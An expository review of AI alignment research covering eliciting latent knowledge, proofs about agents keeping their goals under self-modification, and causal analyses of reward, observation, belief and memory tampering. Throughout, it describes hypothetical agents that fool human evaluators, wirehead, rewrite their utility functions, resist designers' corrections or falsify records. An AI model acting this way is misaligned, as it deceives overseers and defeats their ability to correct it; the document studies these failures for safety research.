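If an agent's model already represents the difference between a diamond and a picture of one, designers might be able to train it to report which is there. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) call this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), in a report of the same name written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond. A learned model called the predictor predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge these predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions that lead to the videos they like. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so a plan that let a thief take the diamond and left a convincing picture in front of the camera could be rated as highly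 as one that kept the diamond safe. But the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, or it could not have predicted the picture.

Designers could try to extract this knowledge by adding a "reporter", a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones.

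Christiano and colleagues describe two possible reporters. The direct translator finds the diamond's position in the predictor's model and puts it into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. If people label a thousand training videos correctly, both reporters match every label. If people mislabel ten of them, the human simulator matches all thousand labels and the direct translator matches 990, so training would favour the simulator. The two give different answers when tampering is good enough to fool a person, which is when an honest answer matters most.

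More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them. A sophisticated enough plan might fool every camera, and they think it is dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

A direct translator could supply the matching step that Hibbard left open. Designers could give the agent a utility of 1 whenever the honest answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" was yes. Christiano and colleagues suggest that answers to even very narrow questions may be enough to define an acceptable utility function for a powerful AI. If the designers ended up with a human simulator instead, the agent would gain utility by fooling people.

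### Attempts at a solution

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) within a year. Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited proposals. Its *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 among 197 entries. The winning proposals overcame the counterexamples ARC had already published, but ARC found new difficulties for the main approaches.

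One winning idea was to penalise reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly. In its example, a thief puts up a screen showing a film of the diamond, and does so faster at each attempt until the screen goes up between two frames of the camera's video. The human simulator's answer then jumps from "gone" to "safe", although the robbery has barely changed, while the direct translator's answer stays the same. ARC replied that a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, in which case adding the word "not" would change its internal state only slightly but greatly change what it represents. This kind of counterexample shows that a method could fail with some possible predictor, but not that it would fail with the models people actually train.

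The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then tried to distinguish real safety from tampering by how the prediction comes about. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the aim as separating cases where the network predicts that the diamond will stay from cases where it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras. This requires an explanation of how the network normally reaches its predictions. A former ARC researcher writes in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) that it is always somewhat unclear what counts as explaining a model's behaviour well enough. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested several detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* and found that some did well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. ARC has not given up on the approach, which its returning executive director calls "an ambitious bet"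 in *Returning to ARC*.

Other researchers look for knowledge directly in a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier findings that activations can indicate whether a statement is true even when the text is misleading. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes, small classifiers trained on activations, generalise reasonably well from limited supervision. It also identifies the main difficulty as finding patterns that still hold for questions whose answers people cannot check. Success on checkable questions does not rule out a human simulator, because on those questions the truth is usually what a person would believe.

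Some methods use no human labels and rely on concepts the model already has. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a test designed to make its own method fail. The researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but asked a model only which poem was better. The method did no better than chance because this preference wasn't part of the model's concept of a good poem. Hibbard's agent would have the same problem if its specification matched nothing in its learned model of the world.

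The opposite difficulty arises when the model has a concept that stands out more than the intended one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, note that the usual test datasets often contain no feature more prominent than truth. They built datasets that do contain such a feature, and others with unbalanced training examples or with questions the model could not give a well-defined answer to. They tested methods that use no labels and methods that train on easy questions to get truthful answers to hard ones. No method performed reliably on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only partly.

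Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, even if nobody built one into it. They recover the model by offering the agent choices. For example, a robot might have to choose between making a door open at most seven times in ten pushes and making it open at least eight times. Its choice indicates how likely a push is to open the door.

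Their bound on the error of a recovered probability P is

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the largest number of steps in the goals and δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If P is 0.5, n is 51 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 0.1. But the proof covers only environments that the agent can observe completely, and the person asking the questions already has names for all the states. A fake diamond is a problem because people lack both of these advantages.

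In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) set out the ELK problem with diagrams that relate an agent's training environment to its representation of the world. But they also show that correct feedback during training can, under certain circumstances, give an agent an incentive to answer honestly. In the SmartVault, people could give such feedback about tampering they had staged or later discovered, but not about tampering they never detected.

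## Proofs that an agent keeps its goals, and what they assume

An agent with a state-based goal has no reason to fake its observations as long as it keeps that goal. But if it can rewrite its own code, it might replace its utility function with one that faked observations would satisfy, or with one that always returns the maximum. Omohundro argued informally that a planning agent would not do this. Later papers turned his argument into proofs, which hold only for agents that plan in a particular way.

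### Omohundro's argument

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. One of these is goal preservation. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a restatement from Omohundro's company Self-Aware Systems, gives the example of a chess robot that someone tries to change so that it also values checkers. The robot predicts that the change would make it play less chess, and it resists because it still values only chess when it decides.

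*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explains the logic with an AI that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. Because the AI hasn't switched yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, so it will usually keep its old goal.

Self-Aware Systems describes exceptions. A system that had become very poor might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept a new goal that kept part of the old one if the alternative was destruction. In both cases, the agent expects giving up part of its present goal to serve that goal better than keeping all of it. Omohundro's reasoning therefore supports the rule that an agent changes its goal only when it expects the change to serve its present goal. Such an agent will usually keep its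 goal, but not always.

The argument also depends on the agent having a utility function to protect. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critical review of Omohundro's paper, identifies a key assumption that AIs will seek to re-express their goals as a utility function. The formal versions start from agents that already have a utility function, so they do not test this assumption.

### Three ways to score a rewritten goal

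*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Its utility function returns the latest reward. The agent finds a bug that lets it type a command instead of a move and so replace this function with one that always returns 1.

In their model, each action has two parts, a move in the world and a choice of utility function for the next step. The agent can therefore rewrite its utility function without giving up a move in the world. The agent follows a policy, a rule that selects an action for every possible history, and a new utility function leads to a new policy. Each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1.

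Everitt and colleagues compare three agents, which calculate the value of an action at time t as follows:

Hedonistic: E[uₜ₊₁(h) + γ · V(h, π)]

Ignorant: E[uₜ(h) + γ · V(h, π)]

Realistic: E[uₜ(h) + γ · V(h, πₜ₊₁)]

E is the average over possible observations, h is the history including the latest one, and V is the value of everything that follows. The hedonistic agent scores each step by the utility function it will have after that step, while the ignorant and realistic agents use their present function throughout. The last symbol in each line is the policy the agent expects to follow from then on. The hedonistic and ignorant agents expect to keep following π, the policy they are evaluating. The realistic agent expects to follow πₜ₊₁, the new policy that the rewrite will give it.

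Suppose γ is 0.9, good chess earns 0.5 per step on average, and random moves earn 0.1. Suppose also that the agent would play at random once its utility function always returned 1, because every move would then be equally good. The table shows how each agent values its two options.

| Agent | Keep the present function | Switch to "always 1" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Switches |
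| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | May do either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent expects a score of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy scores higher for it than always switching. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts how its later self will play, so foresight alone does not solve the problem. After the switch, the agent may not care whether it is shut down, or it may care only about surviving to keep collecting its score. The paper leaves open when each would happen.

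The ignorant agent assumes that it will keep playing good chess whatever it does to its utility function, so it expects 5 either way. It has no reason to cheat, but also none to avoid the rewrite, so it might damage itself by accident. Designers could end up with such an agent if they treated it as separate from the world it acts on.

The realistic agent expects 0.5 for its present move and then 0.1 per step from a later self that no longer tries to win, for a total of 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. Like the ignorant agent, it scores possible futures by the goal it has now, which is called present evaluation. Only the realistic agent combines this with a correct prediction of what the rewrite would do, and Everitt and colleagues conclude that Omohundro's argument needs both.

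The proof works one step at a time. Suppose the realistic agent considers installing a policy that would act badly after some particular observation. This policy does worse than the original one after that observation, and no better after any other, as measured by the original utility function. Because the agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, the new policy has lower expected utility and the agent does not install it. Whatever it installs instead is also optimal by the original function, so the same reasoning applies at the next step.

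The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster without changing its behavior. Designers therefore don't have to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function. Such a penalty would be hard to write without also ruling out useful changes.

The theorem assumes that the agent already knows which of its actions would modify it and how. If a robot did not know that a certain command would erase its goal, it would be in the ignorant agent's position when deciding whether to use that command. The theorem also applies to whatever utility function the agent starts with, good or bad. Everitt and colleagues note that if the designers made a mistake in the function, a realistic agent would resist their attempts to correct it. The agent might also modify itself to stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility.

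### Hibbard's Proposition 4

Hibbard had already published a shorter proof in *Model-based Utility Functions*, as Proposition 4. His agent also chooses an action and its next policy together. If policy π responds to history h with action a′ and next policy π′, its value is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′)

v(π, ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(π, hao)

These are Ring and Orseau's planning equations, with γ in place of their horizon function and a policy choosing each action. The agent's own policy, π*, always picks the action and next policy with the highest value. Hibbard makes three assumptions:

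- The discount factor γ is constant.
- The environment cannot read or change the agent's program.
- The agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

He then proves by contradiction that the agent never changes its policy.

1. Suppose that after some history h the agent does switch to a different policy π′, along with an action a′. It switches only for a strict improvement, so v(π′, ha′) is greater than v(π*, ha′).
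2. Both values are averages over the same observations with the same probabilities. For the first average to be higher, there must be at least one observation o after which π′ is worth more than π*. Let h′ be the history up to and including that observation.
3. At h′, the value of each policy is u(h′) plus γ times the value of what it does next. The terms u(h′) and γ are the same on both sides, so they cancel. What π′ does next must therefore be worth more than what π* does next.
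4. But π* always picks the most valuable action and next policy available, so nothing can be worth more than its choice. The supposed switch is impossible.

Without constant discounting, an agent may disagree with its later self even if its goal never changes. Suppose it gives a weight of 1 to the current day, 0.5 to the next day and 0.4 to the day after that, and tomorrow it must choose between a utility of 0.6 that day and 0.9 the day after. Today it prefers to wait, because 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 is more than 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Tomorrow it will prefer not to wait, because 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 is more than 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Judged by today's weights, the agent would gain by rewriting its later self to wait. A constant γ prevents this disagreement, because each further day of delay lowers the value by the same proportion.

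The second step of the proof assumes that the environment has no access to the agent's program. If other agents could read it, they might treat the agent differently depending on which policy it ran. The two averages would then use different probabilities, and a policy could be worth more simply because of how others reacted to it.

The third assumption is that when a modification brings no gain, the agent won't go to the effort of making it. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result would then also hold for the ignorant agent, which sees no gain in any modification. That agent would keep its utility function only because of this rule for ties, and without the rule it might switch to "always 1". Their own theorem holds however the agent breaks ties. It shows that every optimal realistic agent makes only harmless changes, whereas Hibbard shows that there is an optimal agent that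 never modifies itself.

The proposition covers changes to the utility function and the discount factor. It cannot show whether the agent should adopt a more accurate model of the world, because, as Hibbard notes, the agent has to judge a model by looking back at its history instead of forward.

### Small mistakes that grow

Both proofs assume that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, replace this agent with an "ε-optimizer", whose choices are worth at most ε less than the best ones. They find that if such an agent can modify itself, it can become very bad at pursuing its original goal even when ε is very small.

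The cause is discounting. If the agent's modifications lead to a loss of δ at time t, the loss counts for only γᵗ⁻¹ · δ when the agent makes its plan at time 1. The agent may tolerate any loss that looks no larger than ε from there, so the expected loss at time t can be as large as

ε / γᵗ⁻¹

up to the maximum of 1 / (1 − γ), at which point the agent gets nothing it originally valued.

With a γ of 0.9 and an ε of 0.01, the agent can achieve at most 10 from any point onwards. The possible loss is 0.01 at the start, about 0.1 after 22 steps, about 1 after 44 steps and the full 10 after 66 steps. For example, the chess player might install a successor that plays perfectly for 66 steps and then loses every game. At the moment of installation, the lost games count for only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, slightly less than 0.01, so the agent may overlook them.

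An agent that cannot modify itself, but plans to within the same ε at every step, never falls more than 0.01 short. A self-modifying agent can fall further short because it can hand its later decisions to a policy that does not meet this standard. A lower γ makes the decline faster because the agent gives less weight to the distant future.

Tětek and colleagues found no such growth when the agent plans perfectly but its utility function, beliefs or discount factor are slightly wrong. If the utility function is off by at most 0.01 at every step, the loss at any time is at most 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9), or 0.2. If the probabilities the agent gives to its next observation are off by at most 0.01, the bound is about 1.65. This bound is larger than the imperfect planner's loss in its first few dozen steps, but it does not grow, because the agent never makes a change that looks worse by its own nearly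 correct standard.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect planner will deteriorate this badly. They assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody can correct it. The loss matters only to someone who cares about the distant future more than the agent does. Designers may often be in that position, since they might use discounting only to make planning manageable and still want the system to work in ten years' time.

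If ε is zero, the growing loss disappears and the result of Everitt and colleagues holds again, but only "almost surely", meaning it could fail in situations with probability zero. The agent in the original model gives every observation a nonzero probability, so this exception should make no practical difference there.

### When changing the goal serves the goal

The proof for the realistic agent also assumes that its utility function does not depend on which modifications it has made. Some goals break this assumption because they refer to the agent itself. For example, a utility function could give 1 at every step when the agent is running some other utility function, and 0 otherwise. A realistic agent with this function would replace it at once, since doing so scores higher under its current function. Self-reference can also strengthen goal preservation, as in Ring and Orseau's survival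 agent, which gets utility only while its original code is running.

Self-Aware Systems' *Positive Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a set of slides, lists goals that refer to themselves among a few cases in which an agent might change its utility function, even though it rates damage to that function as worse than being destroyed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives another example, a superintelligent machine whose final goal is to be stupid. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2019) examines self-referential contradictions as one of four lines of criticism of Omohundro and Bostrom's theory, and judges the criticisms "far from conclusive". Such goals are easy to construct on paper, but few designers would have a reason to choose one.

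An agent also keeps its goal when that goal depends on an unknown fact. Miller and colleagues give the example of an AI that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once the AI proves or disproves the conjecture, it acts on the relevant half of its goal. It doesn't need to rewrite the goal, except perhaps to save memory by deleting the other half.

Miller and colleagues focus more on ordinary goals that others can see. In one of their examples, an AI promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. Suppose the AI gains 10 utility if she is nice and loses 3 by rewarding her. Once Alice has been nice, the AI gains nothing by rewarding her. She can predict this, so she is not nice, and the AI gets 0. But if the AI changes its utility function to include a large penalty for breaking promises, and Alice can verify the change, she will be nice and the AI will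 reward her. The AI then gets 7 instead of 0, as measured by its original utility function. Hibbard's proof excludes this case by assuming that the environment cannot read the agent's program.

A series of such changes can leave an agent opposed to what it first wanted. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. They give in because, under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. Each change served the goal the agent had at the time, but the former paperclip maximiser now works to get rid of paperclips.

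The paperclip maximiser could have protected itself by adding a condition to its new goal that ruled out any later change that was bad for paperclips. An AI strong enough to ignore everyone else would not need such bargains, and Miller and colleagues expect it to keep its goal.

### Reward learners that foresee their own reward

A more basic objection is that a reinforcement learner should have no drive to preserve its goal. If it rewrites its reward function to return the maximum, its total reward goes up, and an agent that predicts its future reward correctly will foresee this. It would prefer the old function only if it calculated its later reward with that function, which would no longer be running. According to this objection, Omohundro's argument confuses the events that the reward function is supposed to measure with the number it returns.

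Miller and colleagues reply that this describes an agent with a different goal. They imagine an AI with an internal memory unit, the "utilometer", that records its progress towards some goal X. They conclude that if the AI tampers with the utilometer instead of pursuing X, people were mistaken about its goal, which was always to maximise the number in the utilometer. On their account, the AI pursued X only as a means to that end, and tampering was an easier way to achieve it.

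The theorems of Everitt and colleagues support both sides. The reward learner in the objection matches their hedonistic agent, which rewrites its utility function, while Omohundro's chess robot matches their realistic agent, which does not. After the rewrite, even the hedonistic agent has a reason to protect its new function, because it would lose its perfect score if anyone restored the old one.

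The reply preserves Omohundro's argument but makes it less useful for prediction. If any system that abandons its apparent goal must have had another goal all along, designers need to know a system's real goal before they can predict what it will protect, and neither theorem identifies that goal. Everitt and colleagues warn that agents built to maximise the reward they receive at each step, as in reinforcement learning, will have an incentive to modify themselves. However, a system trained with rewards does not necessarily pursue reward.

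Present evaluation does not prevent wireheading through the senses either. The chess player's original utility function returns the latest reward, and a realistic version of the agent would keep that function. But Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem does not rule out the agent altering the chessboard program to report high rewards when it is not winning. An agent with an observation-based goal could keep its goal unchanged and still use a delusion box.

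## Causal analysis of tampering with one's own beliefs and memory

Hibbard's remedy for faked observations was to compute success from the agent's world model, but an agent whose success depends on its beliefs might edit those beliefs. In the August 2019 version of their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and Hutter argue that a planning agent would gain nothing by doing so. They support the argument with diagrams that show which parts of the world an agent has a reason to influence. A revised version followed in 2021, with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna as co-authors.

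### Paths from a decision to a reward

A causal influence diagram consists of variables joined by arrows. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one variable affects another. A dotted arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides.

Suppose an agent tends plants in a greenhouse and receives a reward computed from a sensor reading. The intended path is

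watering → plants → reading → reward

The agent acts on a variable for the sake of reward only if that variable lies on a causal path from its decision to a reward. It cannot influence the weather, which affects the plants, because no arrow leads from its decision to the weather. It could paint the watering can, but reward gives it no reason to, because no arrow leads from the can's colour to the reward.

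Some causal paths from a variable to the reward run through a later decision by the same agent. For example, a thermometer may matter only because the agent will read it before deciding whether to open a window. The agent then has a reason to make the thermometer more informative, but no reason to make it show a particular temperature, such as 20 degrees. If another path leads from the thermometer to the reward without passing through any of the agent's decisions, the agent may want a particular reading. Everitt and Hutter say that an agent has a tampering incentive when it has a reason to give a variable a particular value and can act on it.

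An agent also has a reason to want a variable to take a particular value when that variable affects its reward through someone else's decision. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, imagine an AI that uses subtle cues to give its supervisor a false memory that the AI did something good and has not yet been rewarded for it. The supervisor's memory affects their decision, which affects the reward, so the AI can gain by making that memory false.

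By the same rule, the greenhouse agent has a reason to influence the plants, which is what its designers want. The diagram shows all the paths to the reward, and the designers have to decide which are acceptable. It shows the agent's incentives, but the agent's behaviour also depends on the training algorithm, the data and even the random seed. Everitt and Hutter focus on incentives because they expect incentives to predict behaviour better as agents become more capable.

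### Rewarding histories or beliefs

Observation tampering adds a path that the designers did not intend:

covering the sensor → link between plants and reading → reading → reward

The link between the plants' health and the sensor's reading is itself a variable. Normally, healthy plants produce the reading "healthy". If a picture of healthy plants is taped over the sensor, the reading is "healthy" whatever happens to the plants.

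Present evaluation removes the incentive for reward function tampering. Designers can easily give the agent a copy of its reward function, which is typically a program on a nearby computer. Everitt and Hutter do not recommend a similar approach here, in which the agent would score the future as if the sensor still worked as it does now, because the link between the world and a sensor reading is usually very complex and outside the designers' control.

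The 2021 version considers two other remedies. One is to give the reward function the agent's whole history of actions and observations. Covering the sensor is an action, so it appears in the history, and the reward function can assign it no reward. If some fixed plan reliably completes the task, designers can in principle write a function that rewards the agent only while it follows that plan. In one small grid where the agent collects diamonds, the function would reward taking one step up, moving right and then stopping.

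Designers who knew the right plan could program it directly and would not need an agent to search for one. A useful reward function would have to recognise success reached in a way nobody had thought of, and still detect tampering. The history it evaluates must also be genuine. If the reward function reads a log that the agent can edit, there is a new causal path from the agent's decision through the log to the reward.

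The other remedy develops Hibbard's proposal by rewarding the agent according to its belief state, a summary of what its history implies. The belief state could be a probability for each possible condition of the plants, or the internal state of a neural network. Observations then affect the reward only as evidence. An agent that has covered its own sensor knows that a "healthy" reading is no evidence about the plants, so its belief does not change and its reward does not rise.

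This works only if the reward function interprets the belief state correctly. Otherwise the agent may earn reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. The belief state must also represent progress on the task. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent progress only if some possible observation would reveal that progress. If the greenhouse sensor could never distinguish living plants from plastic ones, the model might not represent the difference. In the diamond grid, the agent sees the real diamonds before it adds any fakes and can later clear the fakes from its view, so training encourages its model to keep track of the real ones.

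Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors add that the reward function can encourage the agent to collect evidence by rewarding it only when success is clear. Suppose watered plants have a 0.8 chance of living, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if it is at least 95% sure that they are alive. An agent that waters them and never checks stays 80% sure and gets no reward. If it also inspects them, it has a 0.8 chance of becoming certain that they are alive, so its expected reward is 0.8.

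With a threshold of 50%, the agent would do better not to inspect the plants. It would earn 1 for staying 80% sure, but only 0.8 on average if it looked, because it might find them dead. The designers would have given the agent a reason to avoid more evidence, but no belief tampering is involved, since its 80% confidence is correct for the evidence it has.

### Why a false belief later gains nothing now

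The argument against belief tampering in the 2019 version is that the agent chooses plans using its present beliefs about future states, not its future beliefs about them. The greenhouse agent can make its later self believe that the plants are alive either by keeping them alive or by changing only the belief. When it considers changing only the belief, its present world model predicts dead plants, and it scores the plan on that prediction.

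The difference is a single term in the planning algorithm. An agent rewarded for observations and an agent rewarded for states both start by inferring the present state of the world. They then simulate each possible policy, which produces a sequence of future states S and observations O. Finally, they add up the rewards over future steps k:

Observation-based: Σ R(Oₖ)

State-based: Σ R(Sₖ)

If the simulation includes an action that edits the agent's beliefs, the edit is simulated like any other event. It does not change the simulated plants, so R(Sₖ) does not rise.

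Everitt and Hutter conclude in Claim 11 that none of the agents in their paper has an incentive for belief tampering. They add in Claim 12 that agents rewarded for the states in their world model have no incentive for observation tampering either.

The table shows how this applies to the greenhouse. The plants have a 0.8 chance of living if the agent waters them and a 0.1 chance if it does not. The agent can also cover the sensor with a picture of healthy plants, and it can edit its own belief so that it will later be certain the plants are alive.

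| Plan | Scored by observations | Scored by present belief about the plants | Scored by future belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water the plants | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cover the sensor | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cover the sensor and edit the belief | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

As with the self-driving car, only the agent that scores plans by its present beliefs about the world does the work.

The last two columns agree until the agent edits its belief, because an agent that learns only from evidence cannot expect its confidence to rise or fall on average. If it waters the plants and then inspects them, it has a 0.8 chance of becoming certain that they are alive and a 0.2 chance of becoming certain that they are dead. Its expected confidence afterwards is

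0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

which is the same as before. If it covers the sensor it learns nothing, so its confidence stays at 0.1. The edit raises its confidence from 0.1 to 1 without any evidence.

In the middle column, covering the sensor gets a score of 0.1 whether or not the agent edits its belief. The agent therefore has no reason to make the edit, but in this example it has no reason to avoid it either. It does have a reason to avoid the edit when it has another decision to make.

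### A memory that the agent can alter

A causal influence diagram already represents the agent's beliefs about the world, so a diagram that fully included those beliefs would have to contain itself. Everitt and Hutter mention a formalism that allows this but fear it would confuse more than clarify. They instead use the agent's memory as a stand-in for its beliefs. This approach covers many kinds of belief tampering but not all. For example, an agent could alter its world model to represent rocks as diamonds without changing its memory.

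Here is a simplified version of their diagram, adapted to the greenhouse:

```
A₁ ──→ S₂ ────────→ S₃ ──→ R₃
│      ↓            ↑
└────→ I₂ ┄┄→ A₂ ───┘
```

A₁ is the agent's decision today, S₂ is the condition of the plants tonight, and I₂ is the agent's memory tomorrow. A₂ is tomorrow's decision, S₃ is the final condition of the plants, and R₃ is the reward. The memory normally records what happened, but the arrow from A₁ to I₂ means the agent can also alter it.

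Every path from the memory to the reward passes through A₂, the agent's later decision. The agent therefore has an incentive to make its future memory as informative as possible, but no incentive to fill it with good news.

For example, suppose the agent waters the plants today and can replant the greenhouse tomorrow. New plants have a 0.5 chance of living, so replanting is worthwhile only if the old ones have died. With an accurate memory, the agent replants only when it should, and the chance of ending up with living plants is

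0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

If the agent alters its memory today so that tomorrow it will be sure the plants are alive, it will never replant. Judged by its present beliefs, the edit lowers the chance of having live plants from 0.9 to 0.8, and this difference of 0.1 is the value of the information the edit destroys.

This assumes that the agent making tomorrow's decision has the same goal. Suppose engineers will change the goal overnight, so that tomorrow's agent will pull up any plants it believes are alive. Today's agent may then gain by leaving a false record that the plants have already died, because the path from the memory to today's goal now runs through the decision of what is effectively a different agent.

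The diagram also has no arrow from the memory directly to the plants, so it assumes that nobody else acts on what the memory contains. Suppose the owner reads the agent's records every evening and throws out any plants listed as sick, and that the agent could otherwise save eight out of ten of them. A sick plant has no chance of surviving if the record is accurate, but a 0.8 chance if the record falsely lists it as healthy. The agent therefore has a reason to falsify its record even though it cares about the plants themselves. It could still avoid deceiving itself by keeping an accurate copy somewhere else.

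### What the 2021 version changed

The 2021 version drops the section on belief tampering, including both claims and the memory diagram. It keeps the principle that an agent should judge the future with its current world model, and adds an analysis of what the agent would want to happen to that model.

Two models can encode the same belief differently. One might represent 90% confidence that the plants are alive as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose the reward is the first number. With the first model, the agent gets a reward of 0.9 when it is 90% sure that the plants are alive. With the second, it gets only 0.1 for that belief, and it would get 0.9 for being 90% sure that they are dead. Switching from the first model to the second would therefore turn an agent that waters plants into one that kills them. The agent might cause this switch by tampering, but ordinary further training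 could also cause it.

An agent that foresees this may want to preserve its present world model. It resembles the realistic agent in the proofs of goal preservation, because it predicts that its later self will act on the later model. It could also protect its goal by ensuring that the reward function changes to match any change in the model. An agent that instead plans as if it will base all its later actions on its present model has no incentive to influence the model. Both results assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

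The 2019 argument was that an agent has no reason to give itself false beliefs. The 2021 result is about keeping the same model, which is different from keeping an accurate one. If the greenhouse agent's model was wrong about how much water the plants need, preserving the model would also preserve the mistake. Designers who planned to keep training the model might prefer an agent that ignores changes to it, but that agent would have no particular reason to protect the model from damage. Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors describe the same trade-off for changes to the reward function.

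### Agents the argument does not cover

The argument fails if designers reward the agent for its future mental states. In the diagram, this adds an arrow from the agent's later beliefs to its reward, so the agent gains by making those beliefs favourable.

Designers could do this by accident when they use belief-based rewards. In the 2021 version, the agent scores a plan by what its present model would conclude from future observations, so editing its later belief does not change the score. If the designers instead had a program read the agent's actual confidence every evening and set the reward from that, editing the belief would change the reward. The two methods would give the same rewards as long as the agent never tampered, so ordinary testing might not reveal which one the designers built.

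Claim 11 also covers only model-based agents, which choose actions by predicting their consequences. A model-free agent learns from experience how much reward tends to follow each action, and may never explicitly predict what will happen to the plants. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter distinguish agents that simulate possible futures and score them with their present reward function from agents that predict the rewards they will later receive. They think the first kind probably has to be model-based, because a model-free agent seems unable to separate the simulation from the reward, but they leave open whether someone could build a model-free agent that can.

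Suppose a model-free agent tries each of the three greenhouse plans many times. Its estimates of their rewards will approach 0.8, 1 and 1 if the reward comes from the sensor, or 0.8, 0.1 and 1 if it comes from the agent's later confidence. The agent can learn the middle column of the table only if somebody checks the plants and rewards it for their real condition. It would usually have to tamper by chance before it could learn that tampering increases its reward, whereas a planner could work this out in advance. The distinction is blurry, because a model-free agent may build an implicit model of its environment as it learns to estimate reward.

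Finally, the argument can fail inside a system whose parts have different incentives. Some systems contain a learned world model and a separate policy optimiser, which searches for actions that the model predicts will earn high reward. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that flooding the greenhouse gives the plants a 0.99 chance of living. The optimiser will choose to flood it, because the model predicts only a 0.8 chance with normal watering. Researchers have observed this behaviour, called model exploitation, in practice.

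Everitt and Hutter explain that this does not contradict their claims, because the agent in those claims is the whole system, including the world model. For the optimiser, the world model is part of the environment, and a causal path runs from the optimiser's choices through the model's predictions to its reward. Flooding the greenhouse exploits an error already in the model. If the optimiser could also influence the model's training data, it might have a reason to introduce new errors.

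They think this failure may be less dangerous than other kinds of tampering because it usually makes the agent ineffective. An agent that wireheads may remain very capable and can use its abilities to protect its source of reward. An agent that acts on a bad model is more likely to fail at whatever it tries, although it can still cause damage, such as flooding a greenhouse.

### When the environment alters the memory

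An agent that doesn't want to falsify its memory may still have a false one, because something else may have changed it. Orseau and Ring ask whether an agent with unlimited computing power could detect this. In their model, the environment writes the agent's entire memory at every step, and the agent at first assumes that this memory is its true history.

The agent can check whether it would have taken the actions recorded in its memory. Suppose the greenhouse agent always waters dry soil, but its memory contains a day when the soil was dry and the agent did nothing. It can then be certain that the record is false.

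However, an environment can pass this check and still alter the memory any number of times. It might let the agent act for ten steps, delete the last five from its memory, and change the last observation that remains. The memory still passes the check because the agent really did take all the recorded actions and had not yet responded to the altered observation. Each time the environment repeats this process, the agent's memory grows by five steps, and the agent never discovers that it has lost another five.

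An agent with a reliable clock could tell that steps were missing, but the environment could insert a fake history of the right length. For that history to be convincing, the environment would have to predict what the agent would have done in it. Orseau and Ring argue that this is possible for agents that seek reward or try to predict their observations, because in some environments both eventually behave predictably. An environment could then switch such an agent between two false histories indefinitely.

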